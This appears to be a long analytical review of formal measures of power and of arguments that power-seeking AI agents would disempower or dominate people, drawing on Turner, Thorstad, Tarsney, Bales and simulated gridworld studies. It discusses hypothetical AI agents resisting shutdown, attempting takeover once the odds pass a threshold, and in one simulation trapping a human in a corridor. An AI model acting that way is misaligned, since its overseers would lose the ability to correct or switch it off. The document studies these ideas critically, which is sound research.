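A walled village has one gate and a gatekeeper who answers to nobody. A villager gets 0.9 from a day at the market outside and 0.2 from a day at home. If he usually opens the gate, shutting it for a day would cause her a loss of 0.7, so he has a power of 0.7 over her. If he usually keeps it shut, he is already doing his worst, and his power over her is 0. This can't be right, because she needs his permission to go out in both cases. The formula counts harm he could add but not benefits he withholds. We could fix this by comparing the best and the worst he could do, which gives 0.7 in both cases.

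The formula also has trouble measuring lasting control. Suppose 30 days remain and there is no discounting. A gatekeeper who could brick up the gate in one day has a power of 21, because the woman inside would lose 0.7 on each of the 30 days. A gatekeeper who has to shut the gate again every morning has a power of only 0.7, although he could keep her in for just as long.

If the village has two gates and a different man guards each, neither man alone has any power over her, but together they can lock her in. When there are several agents, Li and Dennis average the agents' scores, which gives 0 here. They leave better ways of combining the scores to later work.

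Being able to reduce someone's payoff is also different from controlling her choices. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization (2024)*, which builds on the measure, describes power as influence over another agent's "decision-making and utility", but the original formula covers only utility. A vandal who could smash her windows scores well on it even if his threats would not make her do anything. The formula also takes the available actions as given, so it can miss earlier agenda-setting, such as who decided long ago that the village should have only one gate.

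Oberman avoids some of these problems by measuring what a person can guarantee. In his model, a person follows an adviser's advice in a fraction ε of cases and otherwise makes his own choice. The person's power is the most value he can secure whatever the adviser says, calculated separately for each goal he might have. The adviser's power is how far it could move events from the course they would have taken if the person had acted by default.

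Suppose a driver follows his navigation app 30% of the time and must choose between a road worth 1 to him and a road worth 0. The worst possible app would send him down the bad road whenever he followed it, so he can guarantee an average of 0.7 per trip. If he starts following it half the time, the guarantee drops to 0.5. It drops even if the app always recommends the good road, because Oberman measures power against what the other party *could* do, an approach he takes from Pettit's account of freedom.

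He proves that if the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, giving the adviser more influence never improves the person's guarantee for any goal. The proof doesn't assume a distribution of goals. But it applies only to a person who either obeys or ignores the advice, so it doesn't cover a driver who sees a strange detour on the screen, guesses that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road.

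Oberman's adviser can also make people rely on it more over time, which a one-step measure would largely miss. In his worked example, the adviser is rewarded for the user's approval, and its best policy builds up reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

### Hermit, gatekeeper, manipulator

The next three cases do not come from the literature. In each, rewards are drawn uniformly at random and the agent has n options, any of which it can reach in one step and stay in, so its POWER is n/(n + 1).

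The hermit has nine places he can go and stay, which gives him a POWER of 0.9. His actions neither add nor remove options for anyone else. In Dowding's terms, he has plenty of outcome power and no social power.

The village gatekeeper cares only about whether the gate is open or shut. He has two options and a POWER of ⅔. The villager can stay at home or go to the market, the mill or the church, which are all outside the wall. She has four options and a POWER of 0.8 when the gate is open, but only one option and a POWER of 0.5 when it is shut. The gatekeeper has less POWER than the hermit, and less than the villager has when the gate is open, but he can reduce hers to 0.5 by shutting it.

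Widening his goals to include where the villager is does not by itself raise his score. If she goes to the market whenever the gate is open, he still has only two outcomes to choose from, and his POWER is still ⅔. If he can also order her about by threatening to shut the gate, he can put her in any of the four places with the gate open, or shut it and keep her at home. That gives him five outcomes and a POWER of 0.83, which is still lower than the hermit's. Control over another person can therefore raise POWER, as Allen and Lukes would expect, but only if the controller can direct her and the modeller includes her location in his possible goals.

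His score also doesn't depend on how many people are behind the wall. If a hundred villagers have the same options and act out of habit, the gatekeeper's POWER is still ⅔, while the POWER the villagers stand to lose adds up to 30.

Basteck and Lojkine describe such mismatches by separating a person's *freedom* from her *power over others*. They hold fixed what everyone else wants and list the outcomes she could bring about by wanting something different. Her freedom is the variety in her own outcomes, and her power over others is the variety in theirs. If Ann picks one of two rooms and Bob gets the other, she has both, because she chooses between two outcomes for herself and two for him. If Ann always gets the same room, but her answers on a form decide whether Bob or Carol gets the last one, she has no freedom but has power over both of them. Economists call rules like this *bossy*, because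 someone can change what others get without changing what she gets.

By this count, the gatekeeper's freedom and his power over the villager are equal, since each position of the gate produces one outcome for him and one for her. He would become bossy if he stopped caring about the gate. He could still shut in the entire village, but all his outcomes would be equally good to him, so his POWER would fall to ½, the same as a prisoner's in a locked cell.

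The manipulator tells the villager for years that decent people stay at home, until she believes it. He doesn't touch the gate or threaten anyone. She used to get 0.9 from the market and 0.2 from home. She now gets 0.95 from home and little from anywhere else, so she stays in. This is Lukes's third dimension of power, but it leaves her POWER at 0.8, because she can still reach all four places and POWER averages over every goal she might have had.

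Using only her actual goal makes things worse. Her POWER would then be the reward of her favourite place, which would rise from 0.9 to 0.95. To record a loss, we have to score her new life by her old wants, which gives 0.2 a day instead of 0.9. But a friend who had honestly taught her to enjoy gardening might produce the same numbers, so we would still need a reason to judge her by her old wants. Oberman leaves changes in people's goals to future work. He describes the victim of such a change as having "hands free and aim moved". His guarantee is worked out for fixed goals, so it wouldn't change either.

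Here is how the main notions of power treat the three cases, with the gate normally open.

| Notion | Hermit | Gatekeeper | Manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own POWER | 0.9 | 0.67 | Depends on his other options |
| Effect on someone else's POWER | None | 0.8 falls to 0.5 | None |
| Dahl's M | 0 | 1, if she would otherwise go out | Up to 1, if we know what she would have done without him |
| Li and Dennis's measure | 0 | 0.7 | A loss only by her old wants, and only if one step is enough to change them |
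| Domination | No | Yes, unless something checks him | Yes, if he can deceive her at will |
| Lukes's third dimension | No | No | Yes, if staying in is against her interests |

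## Does keeping options open mean dominating others?

The village gatekeeper can shut in a hundred people, yet he has less POWER than the hermit, who controls nobody. An agent's POWER therefore doesn't tell us whether it dominates anyone. But agents that try to increase their POWER might still end up dominating other people, or ruining them, and much of the worry about advanced AI rests on the idea that they would. The argument has four premises:

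1. For most goals, the best course of action leads to more POWER.
2. In the real world, that course involves taking or controlling things that other people need.
3. Those people therefore become less able to get what they want.
4. Their loss of ability is a form of domination or disempowerment.

If all four premises are true, agents with most goals will tend to dominate or disempower the people around them. Turner and colleagues prove something close to the first, for optimal policies in worlds with the right structure. The second and third are only conjecture, extrapolated from their theorems, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking tends to disempower others, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI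 agents would seek power.

The evidence they cite on this point comes from games in which researchers used empowerment, a measure based on information theory. A program that minimises a human player's empowerment behaves like an enemy, and one that maximises it behaves like a helper. This suggests that disempowering people is bad for them. But the researchers gave these programs the goal of changing the human's empowerment, and an agent that seeks its own POWER has no such goal.

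### Would most goals favour more POWER?

The first premise is most convincing when one of the choices is a dead end. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown, like the game-over screen in Pac-Man, as a single state that the agent can never leave. An agent that optimizes long-run average reward therefore tends to avoid both states. Turner and colleagues conclude that such an agent would generally stop its designers from deactivating it if it physically could.

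Thorstad objects that this explains, at most, why an agent that already wanted to disempower people would be hard to stop, not why it would set out to do so. The objection seems right, although people who can no longer switch a machine off have lost some of their power over it.

He also objects to the counting itself. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave but where it can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains relabelled copies of everything the agent could do outside, so the same theorem implies that entering is optimal for at least as many shuffles as staying out.

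If this conclusion is right, we could easily make AI agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. One could reply instead that a clever agent would notice that the ways of counting sheep are much alike, and would value them all about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply. But it means that we can't predict what agents will do by counting states, and the argument that they would avoid shutdown relied on counting states.

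The second answer seems better, and it doesn't refute the first premise. An agent that stays switched on can do things that really differ, such as making steel, writing poetry or curing diseases, and many goals distinguish between them. But this is a claim about which goals agents are likely to have, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Thorstad makes a related point about his own values. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, rob her (−100), blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). Of the 24 ways to shuffle these four values among the options, 18 favour a crime. But adding another crime to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He thinks even imperfect training could similarly give a superintelligent agent values that rule out disempowering humanity.

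Gallow arrives at a weak version of the first premise by a different method. He imagines an agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a one-off decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would make her rich. When she faces a series of decisions, she is somewhat biased towards acts that give her more choices later. Gallow doesn't count this as a bias towards survival, resources or power, though it may coincide with one in a particular decision.

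Like Thorstad in his bank robbery example, he also points out that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

These objections don't show that POWER-seeking is unlikely. As Tarsney remarks, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI agents will resemble a random sample. The first premise is probably true of many goals in many situations, and whether a particular AI system has such a goal depends on how people train it.

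### Does one agent's POWER cost other people anything?

An agent can seek POWER without taking anything from anyone. Turner gives the clearest example, a universe in two halves, with people in the left half and an AI agent in the right. People choose the agent's utility function, which scores each possible history of the universe. After that, nothing in either half can affect the other. Each side's total score is the sum of its scores for the two halves.

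Whatever happens in the left half adds a fixed amount to the agent's score, so it gains nothing by harming the people there. It may still seek as much POWER as it can get in its own half. If people gave it a badly chosen goal, it may also make a mess of that half by their standards. But it has no reason to attack them. (Turner assumes that the agent considers only what its actions cause. Under some other theories of rational choice, it might commit itself to making its own half terrible by human standards unless people ran theirs for its benefit.)

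This is an extreme version of the hermit's situation, and it makes the second premise false even if the first is true. Turner concludes that the danger from power-seeking depends on the structure of the agent's environment as well as on its goal. He still thinks the second premise usually holds in our world, where agents share the same planet. Turner and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an agent that has to prove a mathematical conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, turns the whole Earth into computing equipment.

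An agent on a shared planet can sometimes gain resources without depriving anyone else, though. Bales points out that someone who invents a new mining technology may increase the supply of metal for everyone. A thief deprives the owner, and an honest miner also deprives others if little of the metal is easy to reach. Using resources can also hurt people who never owned them, as when the hermit dams the stream. So whether the second premise holds depends on which resources are scarce and how the agent can most easily get them.

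Keeping options open can even make an agent careful. Turner and colleagues consider a robot in a room with a vase. Their results suggest that the robot will tend not to break the vase straight away, because it couldn't undo the damage and would have fewer options afterwards.

Thorstad reports a similar point from Gallow about people, that disempowering them might remove some of an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Suppose the hermit has five things he can do alone and three that need the villagers: trading at the market, singing in the choir and playing chess. He can take up any of these in one step and stay with it, and rewards are uniformly random, so his POWER is 8/9, or about 0.89. If he dams the stream, he gains a fishpond and a mill, but the villagers leave. He then has seven options, and his POWER falls to 0.875. If the dam gave him four new options instead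 of two, he would have nine, and his POWER would rise to 0.9.

This gives the hermit some reason to keep the villagers around, but not to leave them free. He could dam the stream and forbid them to move away, and he would then have all his old options as well as the new ones. Gallow's point is therefore a good objection to the idea that POWER-seeking agents would wipe people out, but a much weaker objection to the idea that they would dominate people.

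An agent might also want power over people for their labour. Bales thinks this motive applies only if the agent's abilities fall within a range he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak agent couldn't make people work for it, and a very strong one could do the work better itself. The range may not exist, because any system able to control people may already be too capable to need them. If it does exist, AI that improves gradually will presumably pass through it. But an agent inside the range might need fewer resources to trade with people than to force them. An agent would have a further motive to control people who could obstruct it.

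Power isn't always scarce in itself, either. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would go along with any other toppings if one of them asked. Each can bring about any outcome, so each has absolute power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's.

If the friends wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one of them could have the power to get his choice only if the others lacked the power to prevent it. Tarsney finds it plausible that an agent that seeks power in such circumstances will to some extent seek to disempower others. He leaves the question of exactly when this happens to future work.

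### Ogre, Giant and the catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's own case for the second and third premises is informal. He imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, who each get rewards for gaining power. Their reward functions are identical, but this doesn't make them allies, any more than two people are allies because each wants to drink all the coffee. Most of the goals Ogre might have require resources, and Giant keeps those resources to preserve its power. Without Giant, Ogre could do better at a wide range of goals, so it can gain power by dethroning Giant. Turner accepts that most agents don't want power for its own sake, but he thinks they usually compete for the same resources, so the reasoning still applies.

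This argument is convincing if resources are limited and neither agent will share. But it leaves out anything Giant could do for Ogre. If the hermit needs a second person to lift his roof beam, a neighbour may give him more options than he loses by sharing the stream.

Turner's general claim, the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, reads: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A goal is *aligned* here if every policy that is optimal for it, and stays optimal as the agent becomes more patient, does what people want. A *catastrophe* for someone is an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. The conjecture follows, in Turner's view, from two claims:

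- As long as people still have control over the future, their long-term ability to get what they want remains reasonably high, so they haven't suffered a catastrophe.
- Realistically, agents have an incentive to take control from people only in order to gain power for their own goals.

Together, these claims imply that an agent takes control from people because power is useful to it, and that doing so causes a catastrophe.

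In support of the first claim, Turner argues that people with energy, time, resources and competence can usually build a better future, even after something has gone badly wrong. He contrasts this with a fragile goal, such as valuing only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe. Most human goals don't seem that fragile. But the claim depends on a broad definition of control. If pollution left everybody too ill to do much, they would lose most of their ability to get what they want, even if no other agent had taken control. The claim survives this example only if we say that they had also lost control of the future, which makes it close to true by definition.

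Turner acknowledges exceptions to the second claim. An evil agent might want to harm people as an end in itself. He also accepts that an AI system could cause a catastrophe by mismanaging the power grid and triggering a nuclear war. Some unaligned goals are not dangerous, because the best policy for them is to do nothing.

The conjecture could mean that most unaligned goals lead to catastrophe, or only that, when one of them does, power-seeking is usually the reason. In a talk under his online name, TurnTrout, Turner gave the second version, without the "usually". One reader compared the original wording to saying that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of a lack of oxygen. That is true, but they would soon die even with oxygen. Similarly, even if the conjecture is true, an unaligned agent that didn't seek power might still cause a catastrophe.

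People could also become disempowered without any agent seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that small improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and nation-states. As AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken controls such as voting and consumer choice, without the abrupt takeover described in most discussions of AI safety. Preventing AI systems from seeking power might therefore not be enough to keep people in control. This isn't strictly a counterexample to Turner's conjecture, because he considers only a single smart AI system, not the wider effects of many people deploying such systems.

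### When near-absolute power is within reach

The first premise is much stronger for an agent that has a good chance of taking over completely. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises its expected utility can't do better in any other position, whatever its goals are. His orderings leave many pairs of positions unranked, but this matters less when one of the positions is at the top. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can bring about changes its expected utility only slightly.

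How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it would get otherwise. Suppose a successful takeover gives the agent its best possible outcome, worth 1, and a failed one gives it its worst, worth 0. An agent that can expect 0.3 without trying will attempt a takeover whenever the chance of success is above 30%, while one that can expect 0.95 needs a chance above 95%.

Tarsney therefore makes exceptions for agents that already have very good prospects and for those for whom seeking power would have serious downsides. He also describes a world more like the present one, in which even the most powerful can't hope for anything like absolute power, and people who seek power take great risks and give up things like a quiet private life. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI agents will do in that world.

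Near-absolute power also offers a shorter route to domination. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome, whatever other people did, could lock up almost anyone it liked. By the neorepublican definition, it would dominate people as soon as it had this ability, even if it never took anything from them and they could still do everything they had done the day before. The second and third premises would then be unnecessary. (The friends with the pizza don't dominate one another, because each one's power lasts only while the others keep giving way.)

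But this holds only near the top of the scale. If the hermit plants an orchard and builds a boat, he has more options but is no closer to controlling anybody.

### Losing ability without being controlled

People seem clearly less able to get what they want when an agent takes something they need, but the standard version of POWER can fail to reflect even a drastic loss of this ability. In the talk he gave as TurnTrout, Turner describes someone about to be shot by a dozen soldiers. This person's average optimal value is probably still quite high, because some strange series of twitches might incapacitate every soldier who saw it, and an optimal policy would begin with those twitches.

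This is the problem of the winning lottery ticket again, and Turner's solution is similar. He would ask how well a learning procedure of roughly human ability could do in the same situation, which gives the commonsense answer that the victim has hardly any power. When a listener asked how to tell which plans such a procedure could find, he said he didn't yet have a clean answer. The third premise is therefore plausible if we measure what people could realistically do, but we have no exact way to measure that.

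The fourth premise is harder to defend, because people can lose nearly all their abilities without anyone controlling them. Turner's example of a catastrophe for almost everybody is a meteor strike, which leaves people, AI systems and trout all much less able to achieve their goals. But a meteor dominates nobody, because it can't decide whom to spare, and no rule or protest could have restrained it.

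Someone can dominate people without taking away any of their current options. Turner describes an invader who seizes your settlement, fortifies it and hires guards to keep you out. He could still give you what you want by moving out, but he may not. Suppose instead that he lets you stay and farm. You can still do everything you could do before he arrived, but only for as long as he allows it.

Bales's three senses of human disempowerment (domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement) help to separate these cases. He thinks domination would plausibly exist if highly capable AI systems controlled crucial military and economic systems, even if they never used their power against anyone, though he allows that AI systems might set up institutions to restrain one another. Disenfranchisement concerns the influence of humanity as a whole. If a single human dictator made all the important decisions,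 humanity wouldn't be disenfranchised, although almost everyone would be powerless.

The following cases show how these losses can come apart.

| Case | Can people still build good lives? | Could someone interfere with them at will? | Do humans still direct civilisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meteor ruins the harvests | No | No | Yes, what is left of it |
| An AI system uses up the water and ignores people | No | Not necessarily | Perhaps, with far fewer resources |
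| An AI system rules unchecked and keeps people comfortable | Yes | Yes | No |
| A human dictator rules with the help of AI | It depends on the dictator | Yes | Yes, but only one of them |

Bales argues that an AI system with power over people is more likely to incapacitate or disenfranchise them if its goals are broad. He compares two stock-trading systems. The first has the goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, so it would have a reason to get as much work out of people as it could and to direct civilisation's resources towards its own ends. The second has the goal of giving good advice about a particular trade within the next minute, so it would have little reason to do either. Bales considers it an open empirical question which kind of goal AI systems will develop.

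A severe enough loss of ability is incapacitation by definition, so the fourth premise is true in that sense. But it doesn't follow that anyone dominates the people who suffer the loss. To establish domination, we would need to know whether some agent could interfere with them at will.

### An agent that wants to help

Thorstad argues that POWER matches none of Bales's three senses, because even an agent that wants to benefit humanity may seek POWER. An AI system that wanted only to cure diseases would still find money, laboratories and knowledge useful.

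He thinks the argument from POWER-seeking to disaster needs a much stronger claim, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people want some money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because people wouldn't succeed, but also because most of them find the prospect unappealing.

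Thorstad is right that POWER-seeking alone doesn't imply Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But Turner's conjecture concerns only unaligned goals, so the agent that wants to benefit humanity isn't a counterexample to it. The conjecture doesn't apply to an agent whose optimal policies all do what people want, however much POWER the agent acquires.

Thorstad has a better objection when he asks how misaligned a goal must be to cause a catastrophe. In one of his examples, an AI system puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. If it otherwise cares about everything that people care about, it might open too many tea shops, but it would have no reason to ruin anyone. He thinks a catastrophe would require much worse misalignment. The system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or care so much about some other goal that it would accept that harm to achieve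 it.

If the conjecture is that most unaligned goals lead to catastrophe, this is a serious problem for it, because the theorems don't show how badly misaligned AI systems will be. Turner's more modest version avoids the problem because it concerns only what causes the catastrophes that do occur. For the same reason, we can't use it to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

A defender of the conjecture could answer that even a small error matters when an agent optimises hard enough. The tea-loving system might be harmless while it runs a few shops, but do much more harm if it could redesign the world's farmland. The damage would still depend on what else it valued. If it cared as much as people do about food, forests and freedom, it would stop long before it had turned all farmland over to tea.

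Good intentions also don't rule out domination. Suppose the disease-curing system becomes able to override every government, but uses its abilities only to cure people. It incapacitates nobody, and most people are better able to live as they wish. Neorepublicans would still say it dominates them, like the kindly master, if nothing can check it. It could have the same laboratories and knowledge without dominating anyone if people could reliably overrule it.

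## When one agent's gain is another's loss: games and simulated worlds

In an MDP, people are part of the environment, so the model can't show whether they lose power when an agent gains it. A game with several players can show this. In 2021 Stavrianos, with Turner as mentor, extended POWER to games.

Imagine that you are working on a project with a team, and you have some idea of how it should turn out. If your colleagues do exactly what you ask, you will get as close to that as anyone could. If they sabotage you, you won't get far. How much you can achieve depends on what they do, so the definition holds their behaviour fixed. For each goal you might have, it takes the best expected reward you could get given what the others are doing, and then it averages over your possible goals:

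POWER(i, σ) = E[max over a of f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here *t* is the goal of player *i*, *a* is an action, σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, and f is *i*'s expected reward. A strategy may depend on the player's goal and may involve chance. The game lasts one round, so there is no discount rate and no starting reward to subtract. The formula leaves out the player's own strategy because POWER depends on what she could do rather than on what she actually does.

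In a *constant-sum* game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. The main theorem is that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies such that no player could do better by changing only her own.

A player's best reply is at least as good as the strategy she is using, so her POWER is at least as high as her expected reward. The players' expected rewards add up to c, so their POWER adds up to at least c. The two totals are equal only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could improve on her strategy for any goal she might have.

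In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann gets 1 if the sides match, Bob gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so their payoffs always add up to 1, which is the value of c. If both always show heads, Ann wins every round and has a POWER of 1. Bob loses every round, but he could win every round by showing tails instead, so his POWER is also 1.

| How often Ann shows heads | How often Bob shows heads | Ann's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
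|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always | Never | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the last row is an equilibrium. In the row above it, Ann favors heads, which Bob can exploit. This raises his POWER to 0.7 and leaves hers unchanged. Any value above 1 in the last column comes from mistakes that the other player could exploit.

Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities they have. This fits Turner's picture of Ogre and Giant, who come into conflict over resources once they are capable enough. But "smarter" has to mean closer to equilibrium. If Bob switches to tails after noticing that Ann always shows heads, he goes from losing every round to winning every round. Their total POWER is still 2, because Ann could now win by switching too.

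### Is the theorem obvious?

One commenter on the post thought the result was obvious, because if the total is fixed and one player gets better, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected the players' POWER in such games always to add up to the same number, and he didn't believe the theorem when Stavrianos first proposed it. He was also pleased that the proof of this intuitive conclusion used the same notion of POWER as the theorems about single agents. The commenter, who had at first missed where the extra POWER came from, ended up somewhat more enthusiastic.

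Another reader disliked the idea that a group has the most POWER when everybody plays badly, and suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the fixed total. Turner thought our intuitions were wrong here. I think the reader had a point, because the total of 2 counts two victories that can't both happen.

Turner had earlier considered defining a player's power as what he can achieve even if everyone else does their best to stop him. Oberman's guarantee works in a similar way. In matching pennies, each player can guarantee himself half the wins by tossing his coin, so the total under this definition would be 1 however they actually played. Turner decided this definition wasn't quite right. But the one he and Stavrianos settled on makes a player's POWER depend entirely on what the others are doing. The slave whose master grants his every wish would have high POWER in a game, as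 he does in an MDP.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes the total is constant, so that one player's gain is another's loss. We therefore can't use it to find out when real situations are like that. The assumption also excludes players whose goals are merely unrelated, because with two players the total can stay constant only if their goals are always exactly opposed. Suppose Ann and Bob each flip a private coin to decide whether they want the pennies to match or to differ. Half the time they want the same thing, and then they both win or both lose, so the total changes.

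At the other extreme, the players' goals are identical. Stavrianos suspects that their total POWER then equals the sum of what each would have if all the others did as that player wished. This fails for some strategies, because players who share a goal can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two friends want to meet, and each gets 3 if they meet at the harbour café, 1 if they meet at the station, and 0 if they miss each other. If both usually go to the station, neither can do better by going elsewhere alone. Each then has a POWER of 1, so their total is 2, while the sum Stavrianos describes would be 6.

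Turner later added a warning that the post treats reward functions as goals. He now considers this a serious misconception about how AI systems work, because rewards in training shape a system without necessarily becoming its goals. The warning doesn't affect the proof, only what we can infer from it about trained systems.

### A human and an AI on nine squares

The theorem doesn't cover agents with unrelated goals, the case that matters most if nobody has tried to align an AI system with people. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) simulated this case in *Instrumental convergence*, the last of three posts, using a "human" and an "AI" that move around a small grid.

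The simplest grid has three rows of three squares. Each agent can be on any square, including the one the other is on, so there are 81 joint states. A goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to every joint state. The human first learns the best policy for each of many goals while the AI moves at random. The experimenters then hold the human's policies fixed while the AI learns the best way to pursue its own goals against them. This is meant to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior barely changes while it learns.

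The AI's POWER is its optimal value against the frozen human, averaged and rescaled in the usual way. The human's POWER is the average value of its old policies once a fully trained AI is in the world. It therefore measures how well the human does, unlike Stavrianos's definition, which measures how well a player could do.

When the human and the AI always have the same goal, they collect the same reward at every step, so their POWER is equal in each of the 81 states. The human then benefits even more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own. The human's POWER is 0.921 when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner, and 0.914 when they swap positions.

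When the goals are independent, the human has the most POWER if it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. Wherever the human is, it has the least POWER when the AI is in the centre, where the AI has the most options. The AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is, apparently because the AI can exploit the human's predictable behaviour. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5. The agents' final goals are unrelated, but the agents tend to disagree about which situations are useful, which the experimenters call "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

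They also tried mixtures, in which the goals are identical with some probability and independent otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER stays negative until that probability reaches about 20%. This threshold depends on how they mixed the goals. They warn that a correlation would be a poor measure of alignment in the real world, because two sets of goals can be highly correlated overall even if the AI's favourite outcome is the human's worst.

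The AI's options leave the human worse off, even though neither agent aims to harm the other and they can walk straight through each other. This happens because each agent's rewards depend on both agents' positions, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards.

A smaller example, which isn't from the posts, shows how much this matters. A human and an AI each choose one of two rooms once, and the human gets a random reward between 0 and 1 for each of the four combinations. If the AI is locked in one of the rooms, the human takes the better of two rewards, which averages 0.67. If the AI is free and has unrelated goals, the human can only pick the room that is better on average, and averages 0.62. If the AI has the same goal and chooses the best room for that goal after the human has picked, the human averages 0.78.

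| The human's goal | POWER if the AI has one option | If the AI has two |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the AI's | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| The same as the AI's | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Only about its own room | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the human loses nothing from the AI's freedom. So agents with unrelated goals conflict only if they also care about the same things or get in each other's way. That condition is a reasonable assumption about people and machines that share a city, but it doesn't hold for the hermit or for Turner's universe in two halves.

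### Blocking a corridor

In the third post, the agents share a maze of 31 squares, which gives 961 joint states. Their goals are always independent. Harris and simonsdsuo varied the agents' patience and whether both agents could occupy the same square. The table gives the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's.

| | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
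| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Making the agents solid, so that they can block each other's path, reduces the conflict between short-sighted agents and increases it between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents care mostly about their next few moves, and each has fewer available when they stand side by side, so both benefit from keeping apart. In one example where the agents are not solid, the human's POWER is 0.680 with the AI next to it in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction. With solid agents, the values are 0.640 and 0.651, so the human is better off with the AI at the junction.

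The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner. A far-sighted AI has its highest POWER in the states where the human is in that corridor and the AI is two steps away from blocking the exit with its body. The human's POWER is much lower in those states. The experimenters hadn't expected this effect, which appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

This is a small example of an agent gaining POWER from control over somebody else. Nobody gave the AI the goal of trapping the human. Presumably the trap is useful because the AI's rewards depend partly on where the human is, and holding the human in place gives the AI more control over the human's position.

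These results may not carry over to real AI systems. The AI is dominant by construction, since it trains against a human who never learns that it exists and can't adapt to it. Two agents of similar ability might reach a truce, or the human might learn to stay out of the corridor. When a reader asked whether agents with identical goals might still fight because neither could be sure what the other was thinking, Harris answered that the model reveals little about this, because the AI knows everything relevant about the human's policy. The worlds are also tiny, and the correlations give every joint state equal weight, however rarely the agents would reach it. Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation, and that real rewards are probably sparser than theirs.

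*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one side's behavior is fixed. Each agent tries to increase its own empowerment (how much its actions can determine what happens to it) and treats the other agents' actions as noise that interferes with its control. The calculation adjusts each agent's range of possible actions to the others' until it reaches a Nash equilibrium.

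They tried this on two simulated pendulums joined by a tendon. A dominance hierarchy emerged when one pendulum was stronger, and the two cooperated when their strengths were similar. The agents had the same kind of aim in both cases, so whether they came into conflict depended on their relative power. Two pendulums are much simpler than a society, but the result suggests that Harris and simonsdsuo might have found less conflict if their human and AI had been equally powerful.

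### Making human power the goal

AI systems with unrelated goals may reduce people's power, so one response is to build systems that aim to increase it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test this with real users. Its assistant gets a reward for its ordinary task plus a bonus for the human's empowerment. It doesn't need to know what the human wants. If heavy boxes block a hallway, it can clear a path without asking where the person is going.

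They first compared the empowering assistant with one that guesses the person's goal, in a simulation where blocks surround a person who is too weak to move them. The guessing assistant did best when it had only two goals to consider and one of them was right, succeeding every time and getting the person there in fewer steps. But with the person in the middle of the grid, its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal wasn't on its list, and to 50% when it had to consider every square. It sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so they were stuck. The empowering assistant succeeded in all 100 trials, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for the guessing assistant at its best.

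Du and colleagues then had 20 people play *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft, with an AI copilot. Empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so they rewarded the copilot for a rough substitute, the spread of the lander's final positions after random moves. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the empowering one, which had learned to keep the craft stable.

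The players also reported that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control over the lander higher with it, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing, because the lander had many possible futures while it was in the air.

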